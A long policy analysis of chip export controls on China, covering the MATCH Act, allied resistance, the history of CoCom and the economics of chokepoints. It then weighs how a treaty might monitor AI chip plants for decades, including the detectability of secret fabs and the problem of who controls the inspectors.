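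That version also treats Chinese toolmakers as restricted facilities, which could matter more than the ban on finished machines. Aishengna's new DUV machines depend on Japanese parts, and the United States would press Japan to withhold those parts. The bill defines a chokepoint tool as one that no Chinese company makes in high volume at the level of the market leader. When China catches up in a category, the reason for controlling it disappears, although the bill keeps certain tools on the list regardless.

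In early December 2026 the bill was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet voted on the final text. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, whose approval was the last needed, agreed on 3 December to include it. Allies would have 150 days to comply, compared with 240 in the House version. Negotiators had also softened the rules on servicing, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban.

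ChinaTalk argues that the law would make the controls almost impossible to change, because no president could undo them alone. But the House version would expire after five years. If that clause stays in, Congress would have to renew the law several times for it to last for decades.

It is also unclear how much a servicing ban would achieve. According to ChinaTalk, some experts think that China's advanced machines would stop working within a year. But most of the engineers who service them are Chinese, and Chinese fabs could hire them if ASML left. Parts are harder to replace, although the Chinese company RSLaser might be able to supply lasers for DUV machines. American Affairs reports that YMTC lost American servicing as well as new American equipment in 2022. It is still making memory, but it kept its Dutch and Japanese suppliers, so its survival doesn't show that a fab can do without ASML.

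### Why the allies resist

ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. JPMorgan estimates that the proposed controls would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent, according to 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026). ASML has more orders than it can fill, so it could replace some of those sales, and losing Chinese customers now would cost it relatively little. Its owners still have no reason to welcome the loss, and 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) reports that the company called the bill a bad idea that would speed up China's own toolmakers.

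The Dutch government objects to the US bill to curb ASML's sales mainly because Washington would be making the decision. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Yet in June he had joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on chip and AI supply chains, on the Netherlands' behalf, and lobbied against the bill on the same trip (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to a Chinese state news agency's summary of a Politico report (Xinhua, 2026, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*). Germany has its own companies to protect, since Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML.

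American toolmakers complain about being unable to service machines in advanced Chinese fabs when ASML and Tokyo Electron can. Servicing brings in as much as a quarter of some toolmakers' income. If one country refuses to sell, its competitors gain customers and China still gets the machines, so every supplier would like the others to have stricter controls than its own.

A rough calculation shows how demanding it is to keep several governments together. Suppose each of three supplier governments has the same chance q of giving up the controls in any year, independently of the others. The chance that all three still have them after t years is (1 − q)³ᵗ:

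| Yearly chance of giving up | All three remain after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 55% |
| 2% | 55% | 30% |
| 5% | 21% | 5% |

The governments' decisions affect one another. American threats can keep an ally from dropping its controls, and if one country drops them, the others have a reason to follow. The United States may also drop its own. 葉 reports that when European officials complained about the MATCH Act, the White House told them it was Congress's initiative. The administration has also considered loosening existing controls.

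### Retaliation and bargaining

China can retaliate against the controls by restricting materials that the supplier countries need, and it has already won a pause in some American controls this way. In October 2025 it announced licensing rules for foreign products that contain even small amounts of its rare earths. The United States had just extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by those already on its restricted lists, which would have covered many subsidiaries of Chinese chipmakers. After Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of the month, each side suspended its new rules for a year.

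The Netherlands had a similar experience that autumn, when its government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in Nijmegen. China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory, and European carmakers began to run short of chips. In November the Dutch government suspended the order it had used to take control. Although the dispute wasn't about ASML, it showed Dutch ministers how much harm a larger one might do.

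A government that can bargain away a control may be tempted to do so. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats pressed Trump on export controls when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. ChinaTalk expects the MATCH Act to help American negotiators resist bargaining the controls away, because they could say that Congress had limited what they could offer. The Jackson-Vanik amendment of 1974, which denied normal trade terms to the Soviet Union, worked in a similar way. But China may not care which branch of government is responsible. When Congress moved to add the controls to the defence bill in July, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

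### The 44 years of CoCom

Western governments once kept joint technology controls in place for 44 years. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began in 1949 as an arrangement between the United States and a few Western European countries. It had a small office in Paris and no treaty. It grew to 17 members: all of NATO except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. The members agreed on lists of arms, nuclear goods and civilian technology with military uses. All of them had to consent to exceptions, but each issued its own licences and enforced its own laws.

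The members quarrelled for most of that time. During the Korean War they adopted stricter rules for China than for the Soviet Union. Britain dropped the extra restrictions on China in 1957 because it wanted the trade, and most of the others followed. In the 1970s the United States requested more exceptions than any other member, and in 1985 the members relaxed the rules for China, which they now saw as a counterweight to the Soviet Union.

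In 1982 the United States tried to go further by itself. The Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act would cause less trouble, because the allies have had years of negotiations and stand to lose sales rather than energy supplies. The stakes do seem lower, but the Dutch objection to American law applying in Europe is almost the same as the one European governments made in 1982.

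CoCom's most famous failure involved machine tools. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan delivered large milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard, with computer controls from the Norwegian state company Kongsberg. The machines could make quieter submarine propellers. The exporters described them in the licence application as simpler models. An employee of a Japanese trading company reported the sale to CoCom in 1985, but Japan's authorities at first found nothing wrong. After the case became public in 1987, Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and Congress later banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years. Norwegian police found that companies in other member countries had made similar sales.

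The damage is hard to measure because Soviet submarines were already getting quieter before the machines arrived. CoCom's wider effect is just as hard to isolate, because poor factories and the policy of copying also contributed to the persistent Soviet lag in computers. In 1987 a panel of the US National Academies estimated that the controls had cost the American economy $9.3 billion in 1985, and advised the government to give up most controls that its allies didn't share.

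CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia, and members can't veto each other's exports. Today's chip controls therefore rest on separate agreements between a few governments.

CoCom shows that allies can cooperate on export controls for decades despite evasion and frequent disputes. But its members had Soviet troops on their borders or missiles aimed at them, and they traded little with the Soviet bloc. No leading Western technology company depended on Soviet buyers for a fifth of its sales. European governments don't see China as the same kind of threat, and they have much more trade to lose.

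### Why using a chokepoint wears it out

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that a large state can turn its partners' dependence on trade into political power. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended the idea to modern networks in 2019 and called it "weaponized interdependence". As Akimitsu summarises it, a state with authority over the central points of a network can cut others off (the chokepoint effect) or collect information about them (the panopticon effect). A servicing ban would strengthen the chokepoint effect but weaken the panopticon effect, since ASML's engineers presumably learn a good deal about the Chinese fabs they visit.

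The economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger have modelled what happens next. Countries that fear a cut-off support alternative suppliers, even at the price of some efficiency. In their model, power grows disproportionately as the controlling country approaches full control of an input, so it also falls quickly once a small alternative exists. A standard formula shows why. If the controlling country has a share ω of a buyer's spending on some input, losing that supply multiplies the cost of the input by

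(1 − ω)^(−1/(σ − 1))

where σ, which must be above 1, measures how easily the buyer can replace one supplier's product with another's. For σ = 2, an invented value, the results are:

| Controlled share (ω) | Cost of the input after a cut-off |
|---|---|
| 99% | 100 times as high |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 65% | 2.9 times |
| 50% | 2 times |

Foreign companies' share of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases fell from about 90 percent in 2022 to 65 percent in 2025. By this formula, that drop has already removed most of the damage a complete cut-off could have done. But the formula treats all equipment as interchangeable, and an extra Chinese etching tool can't replace a missing lithography machine. The foreign share is still 100 percent for EUV machines, so a cut-off still means having none.

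China imposed supply controls of its own when it restricted rare earths after 2010. A 2025 study by Laura Alfaro and colleagues found that innovation and exports then surged outside China in the industries that use these metals most. Users learned to get by with less, but few new refineries appeared, and China still processes about 90 percent of rare earths. Buyers' responses to a threat can therefore weaken a supplier's control without ending it.

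### What the studies measure

In the best-known study of American losses, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and their co-authors tracked the share prices of American suppliers when the US government put their Chinese customers under export controls. The prices fell by 2.5 percent relative to what the market would predict, an average loss of $857 million in market value per supplier and $130 billion in total. The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers, and the researchers found no sign that they replaced them with customers elsewhere. However, the study covers all industries, and a fall in share price reflects the losses investors expected, not necessarily those that followed.

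Toolmakers' sales held up better than they had feared. Lam Research predicted in October 2022 that the new rules would cost it $2 billion to $2.5 billion in 2023, but by autumn 2023, purchases by older fabs had pushed China's share of its revenue to nearly half. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites two analyses of the effect on research, both from the research institute CSIS. According to one, Chinese firms are designing American parts out of their products, which reduces the revenue that pays for American research. The other, a 2024 study of thirty firms, found no harm to innovation so far. Both could be right, since that revenue was still coming in when the second was published.

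Chinese toolmakers have clearly grown, but it is less clear that the controls caused it. Their annual reports give these revenues, in billions of yuan:

| | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 | Yearly growth, 2019–2021 | Yearly growth, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naura | 4.1 | 9.7 | 29.8 | 54% | 46% |
| AMEC | 1.9 | 3.1 | 9.1 | 26% | 43% |

AMEC grew faster after October 2022 than before, while Naura grew slightly more slowly, though from a much larger base. The earlier years are also an imperfect baseline, because the United States had restricted sales to Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, so Chinese fabs already had reason to look for domestic suppliers.

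*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) traced Chinese patents to the scientific papers behind them and found that by 2025 the patents had become more likely to build on Chinese research than on any other country's. The shift was broad, which suggests that much of it would have happened without chip controls. But a factory can use a patent based on Chinese science and still depend on Dutch machines.

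### Whether the controls have backfired

American Affairs makes the best case that the controls have helped Chinese toolmakers. The October 2022 rules gave them the customers that subsidies had failed to provide, because fabs that had avoided inferior domestic tools could no longer rely on foreign ones. About two thousand companies now belong to Huawei's supply network, and about thirty organisations work on advanced lithography. By 2028 every new Chinese fab could probably get half its tools at home even without government help, which nobody in the industry would have believed in 2022. On this view, the United States gave up sales and influence for a delay of a few years, and gaps in its rules let Chinese fabs stockpile foreign machines while they trained domestic suppliers.

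Defenders argue that the controls have held back Chinese chipmaking. SMIC had a contract to buy an EUV machine in 2019 and, without the controls, would presumably own many by now. It depends on multipatterning, and Huawei's output of AI computing power remains a small fraction of Nvidia's. Chinese tools have gained least in lithography, where the controls have been strictest. Defenders add that the controls' weaknesses have obvious remedies, such as restricting parts and servicing, and applying the same rules to every fab.

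The two sides mostly agree on these facts. One emphasises how fast domestic tools are spreading, the other how few advanced chips China makes, and controls could easily cause both. What matters then is how long the loss of output lasts. Suppose controls cut China's advanced output to a fifth of what it would have been, but raise its growth from 30 to 45 percent a year. Output would catch up with the path it would have followed without controls after

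ln 5 / ln(1.45/1.30) ≈ 15 years

If growth rose to 60 percent, it would take about eight. These figures are invented, but they show that a policy can backfire in the long run and still achieve its aim during the years that matter most for AI.

Choosing between the verdicts requires knowing what China would have done without controls. It set up its main chip fund in 2014 and launched the Made in China 2025 plan in 2015, and it came to dominate solar panels and batteries without an embargo to prompt it. It would certainly have supported its toolmakers. It is less certain that its fabs would have bought from them, and the fabs' behaviour before 2022 suggests that most would have done so slowly.

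Comparing restricted and unrestricted fabs could help show whether American controls or Beijing's policy caused the switch to domestic tools. If unrestricted fabs, which can still import most machines, switched as fast as restricted ones, Beijing's policy would explain more of the change than American controls. If only the restricted fabs switched, the controls would be the more likely cause. Data from before Beijing introduced its quota for domestic equipment at the end of 2025 would be the most useful. Comparing types of equipment is less reliable, because the tools under the strictest controls also tend to be the hardest to make.

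A servicing ban would also test how much the remaining gaps in the controls matter. If Chinese fabs kept their ASML machines running for several years without ASML, those gaps had never mattered much. If their output of advanced chips fell within a year or two, the earlier controls had been weak mainly because the allies left servicing out.

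## Monitoring chip plants for decades

Export controls block sales of chipmaking machines, so they fail once China can build the machines itself or a supplier country decides to sell them. Under an inspection system, countries could keep making AI chips, but inspectors would count the chips at the plant and track them to data centres, where they could check what the owners use them for. China would have to agree to inspections in a treaty, or one country would have to be powerful enough to impose them on all the others.

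### What the treaty draft covers

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The treaty would ban developing superintelligence, meaning AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Article VI covers chip production.

A new International Superintelligence Agency would monitor every plant that makes or could make AI chips. Monitoring would run from the fabrication of processors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) through testing, packaging and assembly, until the chips were in a declared data centre. A plant that the agency couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Member states would also register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and update the register every 90 days.

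The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Members could normally sell AI chips to each other. Selling the equipment to make, test or package them would need the agency's approval, which would depend on how likely the buyer was to divert the equipment or leave the treaty. Non-members would normally get neither chips nor equipment. A plant can keep producing chips for much longer than the few years an AI chip is useful.

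If a member suspected a secret chip plant, it could ask for a challenge inspection. A 15-member council would decide by majority vote, and the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. That is probably fast enough, because a chip plant's heavy machines take weeks to move. But the draft leaves the definition of a chip plant and how to monitor one to annexes that don't exist yet.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) describes a version with a council that at first consists only of the United States and China. Both would have to approve any transfer of chipmaking equipment, and they could cap the yearly output of AI chips so that no member could stockpile them before leaving the agreement. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most AI chips, could take part without signing. It already accepts nuclear inspections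 under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), though it is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A worldwide halt to AI chip production would be easier to verify, because satellites and electricity monitoring can show that a plant has shut down. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, think governments already have the technology to verify a shutdown and to spot the construction of new fabs, but that inspecting working fabs would take significant further effort. A halt would also deprive the world of all the harmless uses of new chips.

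### Whether to rely on concentrated supply

Barnett argues that tracking new chips is much easier than finding chips that companies have already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to an owner, but the data centres Epoch AI has identified hold only 15 percent of those 20.2 million chips. New chips come from far fewer places. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants run the TSMC process behind most AI chips.

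If many countries had chip plants, governments could lose track of new production, which Barnett rates as difficult to reverse. He therefore wants governments to keep the supply chain concentrated and to let chipmaking machines go only to countries that would probably accept inspections later. He thinks a way to make chips without huge plants is unlikely to emerge soon, because chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature.

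Ansari warns against basing a system of control on a concentration that may not last. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, new Chinese fabs and training spread over many sites erode the leverage from that concentration by about 2032. In the optimistic scenario, this happens by about 2036. Ansari also cites a model in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's own innovation, so Barnett's remedy could make the leverage end sooner instead of prolonging it.

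These arguments are partly about different policies. Export controls work only while a few friendly countries have all the suppliers. Inspection could still work after China had its own EUV machines, if China let inspectors in and most AI chips still came from a few dozen plants. Economies of scale will probably keep the number of leading plants low. Ansari's dates are therefore a bigger problem for export controls than for a treaty that includes China.

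Timing matters for getting China to sign an agreement. Access to the best chips is a good reason for it to join, but that offer is worth much less once China can make them itself.

### How visible a hidden fab would be

Koopmanschap and Barten think it is infeasible today to make the most advanced AI chips in secret plants, because such plants would be too large and complex. They expect this to change as dangerous training needs less compute, because simpler plants would then be enough.

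A rough calculation shows how much easier a simple plant is to hide. Suppose a leading-edge plant uses 2,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity and 10,000 litres of ultrapure rinsing water per wafer, and a 28 nm plant uses 700 kilowatt-hours and 5,000 litres. These are illustrative round numbers, not measurements.

| Plant | Wafers per month | Power | Ultrapure water per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge fab | 50,000 | 137 MW | 17 million litres |
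| Small 28 nm fab | 5,000 | 4.8 MW | 830,000 litres |
| 28 nm pilot line | 500 | 0.5 MW | 83,000 litres |

The pilot line would really use more than this, because its air filters and cooling run however few wafers it makes.

Nobody could hide the first plant. *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022) concluded that even a secret fusion device drawing 40 megawatts would be easily visible from its power lines, buildings and cooling equipment. For data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts. They based this on one computer program, which found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Both 28 nm plants would fall below that limit. A fab also has gas tanks, exhaust scrubbers and waste-water treatment, but factories that make screens and solar panels have them too.

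Purchases are a better clue. Fabs buy extremely pure gases and materials from specialised suppliers. The purity data in *Purer than pure* (2025) come from the catalogues of such suppliers, including Linde, Air Products and Solvay. Inspectors could compare the suppliers' sales with the list of declared plants. Machines are even easier to track, because even a line that makes a few wafers a day needs at least one of almost every kind of machine, and ASML ships only about 130 immersion DUV machines a year. Monitoring would work less well for second-hand machines, and in any country that has its own toolmakers and wants to cheat.

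A fab also needs experienced staff, some of whom may talk. Reuters described the secret Shenzhen EUV project in detail less than a year after the team finished the prototype, but by then the project was several years old. So leaks may expose a secret plant only after it has started working.

How much a secret plant must produce depends on how far the compute needed for dangerous training has fallen. In the earlier illustration, the requirement fell from 93,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips to 380 in five years if algorithmic progress cut it threefold each year. Suppose a 28 nm AI chip has a fifth of a V100's speed and draws 150 watts, and that each wafer yields 40 working chips:

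| Requirement | 28 nm chips | Wafers | Power to run the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93,000 V100s (today) | 465,000 | 11,600 | 70 MW |
| 10,000 V100s (after 2 years) | 50,000 | 1,250 | 7.5 MW |
| 380 V100s (after 5 years) | 1,900 | 48 | 0.3 MW |

Koopmanschap and Barten expect a secret fab to remain easier to find than the data centre it supplies. With chips this inefficient, their expectation holds only in the last row. In the first row, the pilot line could make all the wafers in about two years, and the data centre would reveal the project. In the last row, the data centre is tiny and the pilot line could make the wafers in a few days, so inspectors would have to rely on tracking machines and people.

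Even a good chance of detection may not be enough over several decades. Suppose a secret plant takes four years to build and use, inspectors have the same chance of finding it each year, and countries make five independent attempts while the treaty lasts:

| Yearly chance of detection | One attempt succeeds | At least one of five succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| 60% | 2.6% | 12% |
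| 30% | 24% | 75% |

### Ordinary plants that could switch to AI chips

A country might be able to make AI chips without a secret plant, because foundries make many customers' designs on the same machines, and switching to an AI chip mostly means using another set of photomasks. Google's first AI processor, which it began using in 2015, was a 28 nm chip, although it could run models but not train them.

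The treaty draft counts chips made at 28 nm or better as advanced. Members could freely trade ordinary chips of this kind with each other, but would need authorisation to sell them to non-members. The agency would monitor plants that could "potentially" make AI chips, so the number of plants it covers might grow from a few leading ones to dozens, or to hundreds if it included older nodes.

Inspecting hundreds of plants is affordable. According to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities and had about $150 million for verification in 2022. Telling AI chips from other chips is harder. Scher and colleagues point out that today's AI chips are easy to recognise by their large amounts of HBM and their circuits for multiplying matrices. A cheat could use ordinary memory and call the chip a graphics processor.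 Inspectors could check the masks, but they would then see every customer's secret designs.

Checking what leaves a chip plant would achieve less than similar checks did in nuclear arms control, because wafers are easier to smuggle out than missiles. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed 13 years of inspections at former missile plants, where inspectors could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile and X-ray some of them. One person can lift a standard wafer carrier, which holds 25 wafers. With the chips assumed above, each wafer provides about as much computing power as an H100, so a full carrier could hold more computing power than the draft allows in an unmonitored cluster.

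Baker suggests putting sensors in the machines, comparing purchases of materials with declared output, and checking buildings against their plans to find hidden rooms. Inspectors could also examine random wafers. If a plant secretly uses a share f of its wafers for AI chips, the number they must examine for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one is

n = ln 0.1 / ln(1 − f)

For f = 1 percent, n is 230. For f = 0.1 percent, n is about 2,300, and a plant making 30,000 wafers a month would produce the equivalent of 360 H100s a year. Random checks can therefore stop large-scale cheating, but they are poor at catching a plant that makes a few hundred AI wafers a year.

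### What centrifuges did to uranium controls

During the Second World War, the United States enriched uranium partly by forcing a uranium gas through porous barriers, in a building half a mile long. Centrifuges, which spin the gas instead, later made enrichment far easier to hide. The older method uses about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per unit of enrichment work, and centrifuges use about 50. Enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 units. To do that in a year, a plant using the older method needs an average of 1.4 megawatts, while a centrifuge plant needs 29 kilowatts, less than many supermarkets use. Iran was able to build a centrifuge plant inside a mountain at Fordow, and Western leaders revealed it in 2009.

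The know-how also spread through people. Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a subcontractor in the Netherlands and took centrifuge designs from there to Pakistan in the 1970s. His network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea.

The IAEA's standard inspection agreements covered only facilities that a country declared. After Iraq nearly built nuclear weapons at secret sites, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, which requires countries to report activities such as centrifuge manufacturing and gives inspectors access to many more places. But Baker finds that the IAEA still depends mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies to locate secret sites. An agency monitoring chip plants would probably have to depend on such tips too.

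Chip plants have so far become larger and more expensive, the opposite of the trend in enrichment. One exception is the Japanese "minimal fab", a set of cabinet-sized machines that process half-inch wafers without a large clean room, but the features it makes are far too coarse for useful AI chips. Electron-beam machines, which need no masks, might be a bigger risk. At the eight days per layer calculated earlier, ten machines could draw the ten finest layers of 48 wafers in about a year. Inspectors would also have to watch mask makers, which own such machines.

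Chips are harder to control than uranium in one respect. The number of chips needed for dangerous training keeps falling unless governments also limit AI research, while a bomb needs roughly the same amount of enriched uranium as it did decades ago. The IAEA still sets the "significant quantity" at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

### Knowledge and loyalty

The treaty draft would restrict research into better ways of making AI-relevant chips and into more efficient AI chip designs. Banning all such research would do a lot of harm, because phone and computer processors use the same manufacturing processes. A narrower ban might target methods that make fabs smaller or simpler, since a basement fab making mediocre transistors is a bigger problem for inspectors than a giant plant making denser ones.

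Governments would also have to keep track of the people who know how to build the machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries dismantled the existing chips and their supply chain, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild them. That would leave plenty of time to intervene, but the dismantling would also put thousands of lithography engineers out of work. The West faced a similar problem after the Soviet Union collapsed, and helped pay for a centre that gave former weapons scientists civilian work. Governments that signed a chip treaty might have to pay for a similar programme for decades.

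Insiders can help a country cheat. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of secrets about its 2 nm process. Naci Cankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, worries that an employee could also alter production records to hide diverted chips. TSMC almost certainly keeps a list of the unique identifiers in its chips. Cankaya proposes that it publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, a short code that hides the contents but would no longer match if someone changed an entry. This would cost almost nothing, but it would not reveal chips that a plant left off the list from the start.

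Inspectors can also have divided loyalties. In 1999, news reports revealed that American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services. Chip inspectors would see valuable trade secrets, and their own governments or companies might ask them to share these. The treaty draft lets both the inspected country and the country that requested a challenge inspection approve the inspectors. This makes bias less likely but could slow inspections.

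### Who would control the controllers

Whoever controls the world's chip plants can decide who gets advanced AI. Ansari warns that such control could favour established AI companies and help authoritarian governments, and that countries which import chips will resist depending on the few that produce them. The agreement proposed in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) illustrates the problem, because the United States, China and other countries with advanced chip plants would negotiate it, and export controls would pressure everyone else to join.

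Control by one dominant country would make the problem worse. That country could act quickly, without a council's approval, but nobody could check whether it followed its own rules. Other countries would have good reason to build secret plants, and a single election or coup could change what the controls were for. Such an arrangement seems unlikely to stay benign for decades.

Scher and colleagues reply that doing nothing could concentrate power even more, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, one to ten people might control it. To limit abuse, Scher and colleagues would share authority between countries, define it narrowly and make its use transparent. Their comparison is fair if superintelligence is otherwise likely to arrive soon. It is less convincing for a regime that lasts long after the danger has passed, so the conditions for ending the regime matter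 as much as the division of power.

Sharing power also makes the regime either weaker or harder for the United States and China to accept. The version by Scher and colleagues gives each country a veto. The veto would stop either from turning the agency against the other, but under the council's general rules it would also let either block a challenge inspection. The draft published with the book has no vetoes, so a majority could order an inspection of an American or Chinese plant, which would make both countries less likely to sign.

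Ansari describes chips that would need approval from several governments before they could run certain training jobs, but considers the technology for this speculative. Sharing control of the plants would need no new technology. American and Chinese inspectors could work side by side at a plant, and anyone who wanted to secretly remove chips would have to deceive or bribe both groups.
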